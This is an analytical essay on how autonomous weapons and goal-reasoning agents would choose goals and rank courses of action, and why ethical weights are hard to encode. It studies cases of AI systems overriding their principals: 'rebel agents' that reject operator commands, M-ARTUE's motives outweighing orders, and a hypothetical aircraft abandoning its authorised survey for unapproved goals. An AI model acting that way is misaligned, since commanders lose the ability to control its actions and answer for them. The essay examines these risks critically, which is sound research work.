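# Goals and Values in Autonomous Weapons: How a System Would Rank Courses of Action, and Why Ethical Weights Are Hard to Encode

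## What an autonomous weapon is, and what it means for one to have goals

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned simple examples for decades, such as munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons, to discuss whether and how to regulate these systems. Scholars disagree about whether they can comply with the laws of war and whether they should exist.

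Most of this debate concerns the attack on a target. A weapon that could plan would raise another problem before any attack. It might have several goals and several ways to pursue each, and its software would need a rule for ranking these options. A *planning weapon* here means an autonomous weapon that also chooses among goals and plans, rather than only matching targets to a fixed description. Its builders would have to decide what the ranking rule takes into account, and in particular how it treats possible harm to civilians.

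### A broad definition and a strict one

The United States uses a broad definition. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." (2023 wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided they could also go ahead without further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change matters little, because the directive elsewhere defines an operator as a person, as Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The text may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered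 an update within 90 days.

The International Committee of the Red Cross used much the same test in its 2016 definition, which depends on whether a weapon has autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) includes this among twelve definitions from states and international organisations.

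Both definitions depend on what the operator still has to do. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, says the American categories are based on the human role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is, so a fairly simple machine can qualify. The chair of the Geneva talks, whose own definition resembles the American one, explained in a United Nations transcript of September 2026 that a system meets that definition even if it only determines which objects to attack within a category of targets. Choosing which enemy radar to attack, for example, counts as selecting a target.

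For some years, Britain used a stricter test. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine publication, distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and acts to bring about a desired state. It can choose a course of action "from a number of alternatives" without depending on human oversight. The ministry expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, but not necessarily its individual actions.

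These definitions cover different machines. A munition that homes on any enemy radar meets the American definition but not the British one, because it has no alternatives to compare. Of the two, only the British definition describes a weapon that plans. Taddeo and Blanchard's collection includes some similar definitions. Canada's defence department refers to systems that can "independently compose and select among various courses of action to accomplish goals", and NATO refers to systems that decide and act to reach desired goals within defined parameters.

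As a basis for regulation the strict definition has drew heavy criticism from scholars.

Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a parliamentary committee that the British Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomy set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and departed from the definitions of many other states. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, observed that it would seem to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI. A government that defines autonomy this way can promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up very little, a complaint that Taddeo and Blanchard also make. The ministry has since withdrawn the publication containing the definition, according to its web page for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017). British policy now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, an Australian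 Army website.

These objections concern what governments should regulate. They are weaker against the British wording as a description of a kind of machine, if we ignore the word "understanding". Taddeo and Blanchard argued in 2022 that AI systems lacked the cognitive capacities that word suggests and were very unlikely to gain them. But a system can choose among several courses of action without those capacities, as a car's route planner does.

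### What fielded weapons do in 2026

The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the early 1990s, shows how little planning an autonomous weapon needs to do. Once activated, it surveys an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. Its designers limited how long it can fly and how far it can stray. Enemark notes that it apparently has no way to call off the attack if people unexpectedly come close to the radar. Its makers fixed its single goal in advance and gave it no way to recognize a reason to prefer another.

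Newer weapons recognise more kinds of target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, describes the Russian V2U, a munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous. It can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts the radio link. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 against convoys and retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

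Other weapons could act more independently than their users allow. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission while an operator watches, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage. The Altius case supports Just Security's conclusion that autonomy depends on a choice by the armed force as well as on the engineering. A survey of technical capacity alone would overstate how independently weapons operate in practice.

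None of these accounts describes a weapon that compares one mission with another. The drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, perhaps come nearest. Their software could adjust a flight path after losing the signal, and identify and prioritise targets. But operators had chosen the target groups, and ranking targets within a mission is a much narrower decision than choosing which mission to pursue. All such descriptions call for some caution. Just Security warns that contractors use whatever terms win contracts, and the UK Ministry of Defence gave its own staff similar advice about manufacturers who call automated products autonomous.

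Armed forces are meanwhile looking for help with planning from software that advises commanders. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* lists developing courses of action and allocating tasks among the uses of AI it covers. Just Security reports that the American company Scale AI has described agents that would plan and carry out actions in many steps and propose courses of action to commanders. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. The same story reported that a revised American targeting doctrine envisions systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

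CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. The proposal suggests how a planning weapon could be built. Someone would combine software that compares plans with a munition that can attack without human approval, two things that are now mostly separate.

### The vocabulary of planning

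An errand can illustrate the terms. A man needs medicine this evening, and the pharmacy closes in 45 minutes. His *goal* is the state of affairs he is trying to bring about, which is having the medicine at home tonight. The *task* is the work that serves the goal, in this case collecting the prescription. A *plan* is a series of steps for doing the task, such as walking to the stop, taking the bus and queuing at the counter. A *course of action* is a candidate plan, including its expected outcome, that he can compare with others.

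He can see three ways to get there. The bus costs £2 and takes 40 minutes. A taxi costs £15 and takes 20 minutes. He could also take his neighbour's bicycle without asking, which costs nothing and takes 25 minutes.

To compare money with time he needs a *weight*, a number stating how much one criterion counts against the others in a combined score. If he values each minute at 50p, the bus costs him the equivalent of £22, the taxi £25 and the bicycle £12.50. If he is in more of a hurry and values each minute at £1, the figures become £42, £35 and £25, so the bicycle has the lowest total in both cases.

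A *constraint* is a condition that removes an option outright, whatever its other merits. If the man will not take other people's property, he rules out the bicycle before comparing the other options. The bus then wins at the lower weight and the taxi at the higher one. He could instead treat taking the bicycle as a cost. At 50p a minute, a penalty of £5 would leave the bicycle in front, and a penalty of £15 would put the bus ahead. Unlike the constraint, a penalty stops him from choosing the bicycle only if he sets it high enough.

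One goal can also serve another. The man wants the medicine because he wants to recover, and his doctor may have set that larger goal for him. Similarly, at the top of the UK government's scale of autonomy, a system makes independent decisions "within human-defined goals". People might give a planning weapon the broad goal of protecting a convoy, and its software might then form narrower goals, such as watching a particular bridge. Computer scientists use the term *goal reasoning* for the ability to form, select, suspend, resume and drop goals while acting.

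For a machine, a goal is a stored description of an outcome to bring about, and a value is whatever makes its ranking rule place one plan above another. Neither word implies feelings, wishes or understanding. Some governments object even to saying that autonomous weapons are "deciding" anything. Israel's position in 2018, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, was that humans always decide. This may well be true of responsibility, but the software would still rank one plan first, and somebody has to specify how.

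### The legal tests a plan would have to pass

Ethics in war covers more than the law does, but people discuss what a weapon should take into account mostly in legal terms. *Distinction* is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Whether a person or object is a lawful target is a yes-or-no question, but answering it can take a good deal of judgment. Enemark gives the example of a sensor that detects something with the size and shape of a rifle. The detection does not establish who is carrying the rifle or why, and a shepherd may carry the same rifle as a fighter.

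*Proportionality* is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The result is again a yes or a no, but reaching it requires comparing two forecasts that have no common unit. Enemark asks how anyone is to measure the value of a human life against that of a military objective, and he doubts that the exercise is arithmetic.

*Military necessity* is the requirement that force serve a legitimate military purpose. An attack either meets this requirement or fails it. Some technical models reduce military necessity to a number for the target's importance, which makes it a matter of degree, so more important targets justify more force. This change is easy to overlook because the name stays the same.

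*Rules of engagement* are a military's own orders on when and how it may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. A commander might forbid all fire into a district where the law would permit some attacks, or require permission from headquarters before any attack near a hospital. Such rules mostly read as yes-or-no tests. The American directive treats them as a separate obligation, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) lists them with the law of war, treaties and safety rules that commanders and operators must follow.

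These tests mostly examine one plan at a time. Suppose a planning weapon has three plans for protecting its convoy, and all three pass. The first is quick but puts a few civilians at some risk, the second is slower but safer for them, and the third is safest for them but may fail to protect the convoy. The software has to rank these plans, but it can't do so from the test results alone because all three passed.

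People disagree about where, if anywhere, ethics should enter the choice of plan. Some would use it only to rule out options, as the rule about other people's property ruled out the bicycle. Others would give it a weight in the score, so that expected harm to civilians counts against even a lawful plan. Another proposal is to have the commander set the values for each mission. Critics such as Enemark hold that no ranking rule can capture ethical judgments, and that people must therefore make them.

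## Tasks to perform, tasks to resume and opportunities to exploit

In the convoy example, the planning weapon had its goal and only had to choose a plan. A system that works alone for hours may also have to choose the goal. Its orders may not fit what it finds, or a task it broke off earlier may become possible again. Research on goal reasoning deals with these situations. Much of it comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory, which has a practical interest in it because an underwater vehicle may be out of contact with its operators for weeks.

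*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), an overview of the laboratory's work, describes two conditions that make the capability useful. The first is that an operator is not always available to change the goal. The second is that designers cannot specify in advance which goal the system should pursue in every situation, since otherwise the software could simply look it up.

Aha uses the formula β(s, g) → g′, from the computer scientist Michael Cox. The agent, software that senses its surroundings and acts on them, takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal g′, which may be the same goal or a new one.

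### How an agent changes its goal

The laboratory's simplest model is called *goal-driven autonomy*. An operator supplies the first goal. A planner then produces a sequence of actions and expectations about what the agent should observe after each one. While the agent carries out the plan, its software repeats four steps.

1. **Discrepancy detection.** The software compares the sensor readings with the expectations. A vehicle surveying an empty stretch of seabed expects no engine noise, so engine noise is a discrepancy.
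2. **Explanation.** It generates a hypothesis about the cause, such as another vessel within range.
3. **Goal formulation.** From the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state, it generates a new goal, such as moving to a safe place.
4. **Goal management.** It updates the list of pending goals and selects the one that the planner will work on next.

The model does not specify which algorithms carry out these steps. With any of them, a mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones. If the software mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, it may choose a goal that would be sensible if the boat were a warship. The software also cannot respond to a discrepancy that is never reported to it. In tests on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software once could not determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle went well off course, and the goal-reasoning agent received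 no report of it.

A system can respond to a surprise in other ways than forming a new goal. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of a vehicle that currents push off its route. The vehicle can repair its plan, perhaps by allowing more time, or make a new one. It can postpone the goal until conditions improve, or replace it. It can also widen its expectations, so that it ignores any deviation within the new limits. This last response would need close attention on a weapon, because the software would re-evaluate its actions less often.

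### Tests in simulation and at sea

The laboratory's first agent of this kind was ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events. It combines explanation and goal management with a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions the agent can carry out. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a Navy training simulation, and found that it performed well and that each component contributed to the result.

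In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012) compared ARTUE, an agent that reasons about its goals, with two simpler agents, one that made a single plan at the start and one that made new plans but kept its original goal. ARTUE did better than both, and its most successful behaviour was responding to things it could not observe directly. But it formed its goals from rules that engineers had written, so it could respond only to kinds of situation they had anticipated. The results are little evidence of how it would handle other surprises.

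Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on a small underwater vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, in trials that Aha describes. The vehicle had to reach a starting point, survey a region as if searching for mines, and return to its launch point. During the survey, a simulated surface vessel entered the area. It emitted only engine noise in the neutral version, while in the hostile version it also emitted active sonar pings, which the designers treated as a sign that it was hunting the underwater vehicle.

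The software treated engine noise as a discrepancy, attributed it to a vessel within range and formed no new goal. When it detected pings, it inferred that a hostile vessel was present and formed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pings stopped, it inferred that the vessel had left, and the underwater vehicle resumed its survey. The software responded appropriately in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water, half of which used the hostile version.

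These trials show that a small vehicle's own computer can run the whole cycle. They are much weaker evidence that the computer could recognise a hostile vessel. No real vessel took part, the software received sonar contacts already labelled as engine noise or pings, and the designers had decided beforehand what a ping meant. Wilson and colleagues call the work preliminary and the scenario notional. The new goal was also only to retreat, so a mistake would have delayed a survey, whereas a mistaken attack may kill someone.

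The tactical battle manager, another of the laboratory's agents, comes closer to the use of force, though only in simulation. It controls uncrewed aircraft that accompany a human pilot. It changes its goal when the pilot orders it to, when it achieves its current goal or predicts that it will fail, and when a better target appears, a trigger its designers named "Opportunistic Target".

Aha reports 200 simulated engagements, with four aircraft on each side, against an agent that former fighter pilots helped design. The battle manager won 165 and lost 5. It changed goals about five times as often as a version with a simpler discrepancy detector, and opportunistic targets were the second most common reason for forming a new goal. A team had to destroy the entire opposing team to win. The score therefore rewarded useful changes of target but could not show whether anyone had approved them.

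### How an agent suspends, resumes, aborts or drops a goal

Goal-driven autonomy largely leaves open what happens to the old goal when a new one replaces it. Researchers have worked this out in more detail for *belief-desire-intention* agents, which store beliefs about the world, goals (desires) and plans they have committed to (intentions).

Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, use a Mars rover to illustrate the life-cycle of a goal. Some of the rover's goals are to keep a condition true, such as having enough charge in the battery. Others are to reach a particular state and have the form achieve(κ, S, F). Such a goal becomes applicable when condition κ holds, succeeds when S holds and fails when F holds. For example, a goal to explore a certain rock might become applicable at dawn, succeed once the rover has explored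 it, and fail if dusk comes first.

A new goal is *pending* until the agent activates it. It then becomes *active*, unless its purpose is to keep a condition true. In that case, the agent only monitors the condition until it has to act. The agent can suspend or end a goal in any of these states.

| Operation | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Pauses the goal and any plans for it until the agent reconsiders | The rover pauses an experiment to examine an unusual rock |
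| Resume | Takes up the goal again, or returns it to the pending list | The rover goes back to the experiment |
| Abort | Ends the goal after any necessary clean-up | The rover first tells mission control that it is giving up the experiment |
| Drop | Ends the goal immediately, with no clean-up | The goal has succeeded, failed or become unnecessary |

The difference between aborting and dropping a task could matter a lot in a military operation. An aircraft that aborts a tracking task could first warn other units that nobody is watching the target. If it drops the task, they may go on assuming that somebody is watching.

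*Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) gives the conditions for suspending a task. Its example is an office assistant that has to book conference travel and buy a laptop. The assistant might suspend the laptop purchase because there is not enough money for both, or because the user wants to wait for a new model. It might suspend the travel booking because the destination has become unsafe, the only person who can authorise the trip is on holiday, or the user asks it to. An agent may also pause one task so that a single step can serve two tasks, or because the task would interfere with another.

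When the agent suspends a task, it attaches a *reconsideration condition*, such as receiving more money. Once the condition is met, the agent resumes the task by default, but it may instead leave the task suspended, abort it or start something else.

Before continuing a plan, the default procedure checks its *in-conditions*, which must hold throughout the plan, but does not recheck its *pre-conditions*, which must hold only when the agent selects the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues let developers add a pre-condition check, and they say an agent should check both kinds of condition when it resumes a goal. An older system called JAM rechecks a goal's context and drops the goal if the check fails.

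If the designer of a weapon stored "no civilians near the target" as a pre-condition, the software would check it when choosing the plan and might never check it again. An office assistant that failed to recheck a condition might at worst buy the wrong laptop, but in a weapon, how the designer categorizes a condition could decide whether people live.

Harland and colleagues leave open how the agent decides to suspend or resume a goal. Thangarajah and colleagues list several factors that could affect its commitment to a goal, including priority, deadline, cost, likelihood of success and the effort already spent. Effort already spent may be a good reason to finish booking a trip, but it is no reason to complete an attack. The researchers' scenarios involve office work and Mars exploration, not attacks, and Harland, Morley and colleagues (2017) later used a document workflow.

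### Three kinds of task

This literature can be organised by how a task arises. An experiment that mission control assigns to the Mars rover is a *task to perform* if the rover has not yet begun it or is still working on it. If the rover interrupts an experiment and may return to it later, the experiment becomes a *task to resume*. The rover's camera may also detect a green rock, which triggers what Harland and colleagues call a science opportunity. This is an *opportunity to exploit*, a chance to serve the system's wider purpose that was not anticipated in its orders.

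The categories overlap somewhat. The rover's designers had foreseen that it might find an interesting rock but could not know where or when. An opportunity that the rover starts to pursue and then suspends becomes a task to resume. The underwater vehicle's retreat does not fit any of the three well, because its purpose was to protect the vehicle.

For a weapon, the categories are useful because they separate tasks by who approved them and when. A task to perform is one that a commander has authorised, presumably after considering that particular task with recent information, and the commander can answer for the decision. The order may be mistaken or unlawful, so the legal tests still apply. The ethical question specific to an assigned task is whether the system's plan stays within what the commander approved.

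By the time a system resumes a task, the original authorisation may be out of date. People the commander reasonably regarded as fighters may have surrendered during the interruption, which would give them legal protection. Civilians may have arrived, which changes the expected harm and therefore the judgment of proportionality. The reconsideration conditions in the office example mostly concern whether a task has become feasible again. Before resuming an attack, the software would also need to establish whether the attack is still permissible.

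A rule that states how long an authorisation lasts and which changes end it sooner would be more workable than requiring fresh approval after every interruption. Requiring approval each time would be safe but sometimes absurd, because even a target passing behind a tree for five seconds interrupts a tracking task. It would also prevent the system from resuming any task while the radio link is down.

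The goal notation already has a place for such a rule. A designer could put "the authorisation has expired or the people have surrendered" into the failure condition F, and the software would then drop the goal even while it was suspended. The software would still need a way to recognise a surrender, which the notation does not provide.

A system may find an opportunity that nobody has authorised it to exploit. The case for letting it act is that commanders cannot foresee everything when they give orders. A system that ignored an obvious threat to its convoy because nobody had mentioned it would follow its orders but defeat their purpose. The case against is that the software generates both the goal and the explanation that supports it, so no person has judged either. Aha says that most goal-reasoning agents consider alternative objectives only in a fully autonomous mode, and then only within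 the operator's intent. This is reasonable, but people can disagree about what an operator's intent covers, especially if the operator never imagined the situation.

### The patrol aircraft

Suppose an armed, uncrewed patrol aircraft is surveying a road that a convoy will use this afternoon. Its commander assigned the survey this morning. Two hours ago the aircraft was tracking a truck. The commander had seen pictures of armed men aboard and had authorised an attack if the truck approached the road. Low cloud then hid the truck, so the software suspended the tracking task until the sky cleared.

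The aircraft is now halfway through the survey and out of radio contact. The cloud clears, which satisfies the reconsideration condition for the tracking task. At about the same time, the sensors detect a van where the software expected an empty road. The software generates two explanations for this discrepancy. The driver may be a farmer going to market, or may be laying a mine. The software forms a goal of following the van, so it now has three goals to manage.

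The survey is the task to perform, and the aircraft needs no further approval to continue it. Continuing could still be the wrong choice, because the survey is meant to protect the convoy, and following the van might do that better if its driver is laying a mine.

The task to resume involves the truck. When the aircraft finds the truck again, it is stopped beside a busy market close to the road, and no weapons are visible. The truck has approached the road, so the commander's condition for an attack is literally met. But the commander relied on pictures of armed men, and the men may have left or given up their weapons. If the designers stored "armed men aboard" and "no civilians nearby" as pre-conditions, the default procedure would not check them again.

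Storing these conditions as in-conditions would not be enough. By default, when an in-condition is false, the software aborts the plan and looks for another plan for the same goal. If the goal is to destroy the truck, the software might find a different way to attack it. The designers would need to attach the conditions to the goal rather than to the plan. They could also split the task, so that the aircraft may resume tracking by itself but needs new approval to attack.

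The van is the opportunity to exploit. Following and photographing it probably falls within the order to survey the road, although it uses fuel. Attacking it would rest entirely on the software's guess about the driver. The four steps of goal-driven autonomy treat both goals the same way, so the designers would have to add any distinction. They could let the software form goals of observing and reporting but not goals that involve force. Whoever imposes this limit has to accept that the aircraft might film somebody laying a mine and be unable to stop them or warn the convoy.

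### Choosing goals by their utility

The underwater vehicle's earlier software ranked its goals by priority and pursued the highest. Wilson and Aha call that model "reactive and myopic" in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2021), because it chose a goal without considering the effect on the rest of the mission. A vehicle might investigate a passing vessel and then lack the power to finish its survey.

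Their newer model estimates the utility of whole sequences of goals. Each task T has a reward r(T) and a set of costs. The main cost is time, and another may be the risk of collision. The costs can change during the mission. For example, a survey becomes riskier if another vessel is about to enter the area. The software searches for a sequence with a high total reward that stays within a budget, such as the time available. Mathematicians call this the *orienteering problem*, after the sport.

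Wilson and Aha compared four ways of choosing a sequence with two baselines. In their preliminary results, none of the four had an advantage in both reward and risk, although one incurred less risk than both baselines.

Some invented numbers show what this approach could mean for the patrol aircraft. It has fuel for 60 more minutes.

| Goal | Time needed | Reward | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
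| Finish the survey | 40 minutes | 10 | Current |
| Track the truck | 30 minutes | 7 | Two hours old |
| Follow the van | 25 minutes | 6 | None |

The survey has the highest reward of the three goals, but the aircraft does not have time to combine it with tracking the truck (70 minutes in total) or following the van (65 minutes). Tracking the truck and following the van together take 55 minutes and earn 13 points. The software would therefore choose that pair and abandon the survey, the only task with a current authorisation, even though each reward looks reasonable on its own.

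This happens because the score has no entry for authorisation. The designers could raise the survey's reward above 13, but a third opportunity might then make leaving the survey score higher again. They could instead require the software to finish assigned tasks before considering anything else, but that would keep the aircraft on its survey even if the van were an obvious danger to the convoy.

A variant of ARTUE called M-ARTUE did give some credit for following orders. It scored each candidate goal on how well it served several built-in motives. One motive was to achieve the goals that human operators had set, and it became more urgent the longer the agent went without achieving any of those goals. The others were to conserve resources and future options, and to explore. The agent added the scores, so the other motives could outweigh an operator's order.

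### Agents that may reject a goal

Aha argues that some agents, which the laboratory calls *rebel agents*, should be able to object to a command, or even reject it, while the operator is available. Such an agent might have information the operator lacks that the plan will fail, it might detect that someone is in danger, or its software might identify an ethical conflict in the order. Aha expects that a refusal could either raise or lower an operator's trust. In 2018, his group had a framework for describing rebellion but was still working to demonstrate its usefulness in mission scenarios, so the case for these agents was largely theoretical.

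A rebel agent could reject its entire mission, whereas the ethical governor, a proposed software check on a robot's use of force, returns the robot to its mission after blocking an attack.

The patrol aircraft example shows why the idea is appealing. Suppose radio contact returns and the commander, who does not know about the market, orders the attack on the truck. The software could decline and send the commander a picture of the crowd.

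The same ability might also lead the software to reject an order from the commander to leave the van alone, because its preferred explanation is that the driver is laying a mine. In both cases the software has information that seems to conflict with the command. The designers could deal with both by allowing the software to refuse orders to use force but not orders to hold back. This rule would not settle whether the software may refuse an order to abandon the survey, which involves no force but affects the convoy's safety.

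Aha himself warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He calls for guarantees that an agent will change its goals only in ways consistent with the operator's intent, including when it acts alone. The laboratory has achieved a narrower guarantee in a system for disaster relief, in which one program selects goals for a team of vehicles and another automatically builds each vehicle's controller from a logical specification. The method guarantees that the controller satisfies the specification, which can include rules such as returning to base when fuel runs low. It does not guarantee that the first program selected a goal the operator would have approved.

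## How courses of action are generated and scored

Once a planning weapon has its goals, its software must still generate plans and rank them. Military staffs follow a written procedure to do both, and researchers can use it as a starting point for automation. But at several points the procedure relies on human judgment, which a weapon acting alone would not have.

### How a military staff compares plans

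The U.S. Army's *FM 6-0 Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) divides planning into seven steps. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, war-games them and compares them. The commander then approves one, and the staff turns it into orders. The Lightning Press' *Previous Editions (Limited Stock)* mentions a 2022 edition, so some details may have changed. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine has much the same war-gaming and comparison steps.

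In the war game, officers play each plan through against the intelligence officer, who acts as the enemy commander and tries to win. The logistics officer checks whether supplies would last, the civil affairs officer considers the local population, and the staff's lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The commander approves the criteria for comparing courses of action before the war game begins. In a training example, Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander names tempo, risk, logistics, political or international considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. Civilian casualties are not a separate criterion, although a commander could count them under political considerations.

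A common tool for the comparison is the *decision matrix*. The staff ranks the plans on each criterion, with 1 for the best, multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds the results. The plan with the lowest total comes first. Marine Corps University's *6-16 Rank Comparison* teaches a simpler version without weights. The U.S. Army gives this sample, in which "mass" means concentrating combat power:

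| | Simplicity (weight 1) | Manoeuvre (weight 2) | Fires (weight 1) | Civil control (weight 1) | Mass (weight 2) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Plan 2 wins by one point. If the commander cared more about civil control and gave it a weight of 3, plan 1 would win 13 to 14.

An article in Army Chemical Review, a US Army magazine, gives an even simpler example. Two plans tie at 3 points before weighting. Doubling the weight of the most important criterion puts one plan ahead, while doubling that of the least important puts the other ahead. The Army revised its manual in 2016 partly to correct errors in how to weight criteria, so staff officers can evidently get this wrong.

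Ranks also don't show how much plans differ. If one plan would probably injure one civilian and another a hundred, they are ranked 1 and 2, just as they would be if the second would probably injure only two.

The U.S. Army calls the comparison "an objective process" but acknowledges that the ranks and weights may be highly subjective. It tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from "a quantitative analysis of subjective weights" and says that comparing plans on each criterion is probably more useful than comparing totals. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, makes a related complaint about an earlier step, in which planners estimate each side's combat power. It says that doctrine describes this estimate as largely subjective and gives no guidance on how to calculate the force ratio.

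The matrix is still useful to a staff because officers have to state what they are comparing, and the commander can still pick a plan with a worse total. If a weapon acted alone, nobody could overrule the total.

### How software would take over each step

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), from South Korea, is the most detailed recent proposal. It assigns a type of AI to each planning step in the doctrine.

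For mission analysis, a language model would read the order from headquarters and extract its stated and implied tasks. An order to secure an objective, for example, may imply securing the road to it. Park and colleagues want more precision here than at any other step, because a misread mission makes a flawed plan much more likely.

Other models would meanwhile build a map of the enemy from images, text, speech and sensor data. Solid lines would mark units that sensors have detected, and dashed lines would mark units whose positions a model has inferred from the terrain and the enemy's usual way of deploying. This distinction helps a human reader, but software that ran its war game on the map would need some way to account for the uncertainty, or it would treat inferred positions as detected ones.

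The software would develop courses of action (CoAs) by combining the mission, the map and a list of available forces. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a battalion that has to take a hill and a road. They believe that with good data, current AI can generate "all possible CoA options". That claim is too strong, because any planner works from a finite set of actions it has been given or has learned, and even a small set produces more combinations than a computer can examine.

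The software would then war-game each plan against the enemy's most likely response. Today's simulations follow fixed rules, and Park and colleagues would replace them with models that learn from doctrine, past battles and plans that officers have judged to be the best. Such a model would probably reflect those officers' priorities. If their records seldom mentioned harm to civilians, the model would have little basis for predicting it. Testing plans only against the most likely response is less demanding than the American procedure, which lets a staff test them against the most dangerous response as well.

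Finally, the software would compare the plans on criteria such as probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, and recommend one. Civilian harm is not a separate criterion in this list, although an earlier step maps hospitals and cultural sites. The software would explain where each plan did well or badly, and a human commander would decide. Park and colleagues consider a fully autonomous version a significant technical challenge, and hold that people must make decisions about life and death in any case.

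Park and colleagues have not tested the architecture, and they list validation in simulation as future work. Secrecy makes it hard to know how far armed forces have got with similar systems. Park and colleagues cite some public signs, including CoA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which uses a language model to draft plans quickly, and a March 2026 Washington Post report about Anthropic's model Claude. According to Park and colleagues, Claude has helped the US military analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. These systems advise people, so they provide little evidence about software that chooses a plan and carries it out.

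### A design that chooses for itself

A NATO research group has proposed a design in which the software also makes the choice, though for cyber defence rather than for weapons. The agent described in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) would run on a military vehicle's computers and fight enemy malware there. It would have to act alone because the enemy may be jamming the radio and any crew is unlikely to have the time or the skills.

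The design separates planning from action selection. The planning component answers the question of what the agent could do, using two functions:

- f_a takes the current state and returns the actions that are feasible in it.
- f_w takes a state and an action and returns the states that might follow, possibly with their probabilities.

Suppose the vehicle is in combat, a system file has changed, and the sensors have picked up an unfamiliar radio transmission. The function f_a might return three actions: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the whole computer system. The function f_w might predict that shutting down the radio will be followed by a weapon malfunction. The software then applies f_a to that predicted state, and repeating these steps produces a tree of possible futures in which each path is a plan.

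The tree grows very fast. With ten feasible actions at every step, there are a million possible six-step plans. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the software would probably have to *prune* the tree, which means abandoning some branches without following them to the end.

The planning component sends each plan to the action selection component as soon as it finds it. Action selection compares each plan's predicted future with the agent's goals, mainly on efficacy, speed and assumed risk. Each goal has a function that measures how far a given future fulfils it, and the relative importance of the goals can change during the mission. For example, the top priority might shift from keeping the vehicle's data intact while it is parked to protecting the crew in combat. After the agent takes the first action of the chosen plan, the planning component observes the result and updates the plan.

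How long the agent searches for a plan depends on the situation. If the vehicle is parked, the agent can wait for more plans. In one such example, it chooses to plant a fake password file, which may help identify the attacker. If the situation is urgent, the agent takes one of the first plans. For example, when a routine check during combat finds an altered system file, the agent restores the file from a backup without looking for a better plan.

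Kott and colleagues present the architecture as an initial assumption and leave several parts of it for later research. They also accept that the agent may damage the computer it is defending. They think people have to weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing.

### What stopping early does to less harmful plans

Taking an early plan is often sensible, since an excellent plan is worthless if it arrives after the malware has done its damage. Human commanders have to do the same. Frisk and Johansson (2018) note in *Military Operations Planning and Goal-management* that commanders often decide with little time or information, and think simple rules of thumb may suit those conditions better than full calculation.

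Stopping a search early tends to exclude more of the less harmful plans than of the direct attacks, because less harmful plans often need additional steps, such as waiting, looking again or warning people, and so take longer to find. Suppose the patrol aircraft from the earlier example has found the truck again, stopped beside a busy market. A search that examines short plans first will find "attack the truck" almost immediately. It will take longer to find "follow the truck until it leaves the market, look again for weapons, and ask for approval when the radio link returns".

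Pruning can have the same effect even when there is plenty of time. If the software abandons any branch that shows little progress after two or three steps, it will abandon most plans that begin with waiting.

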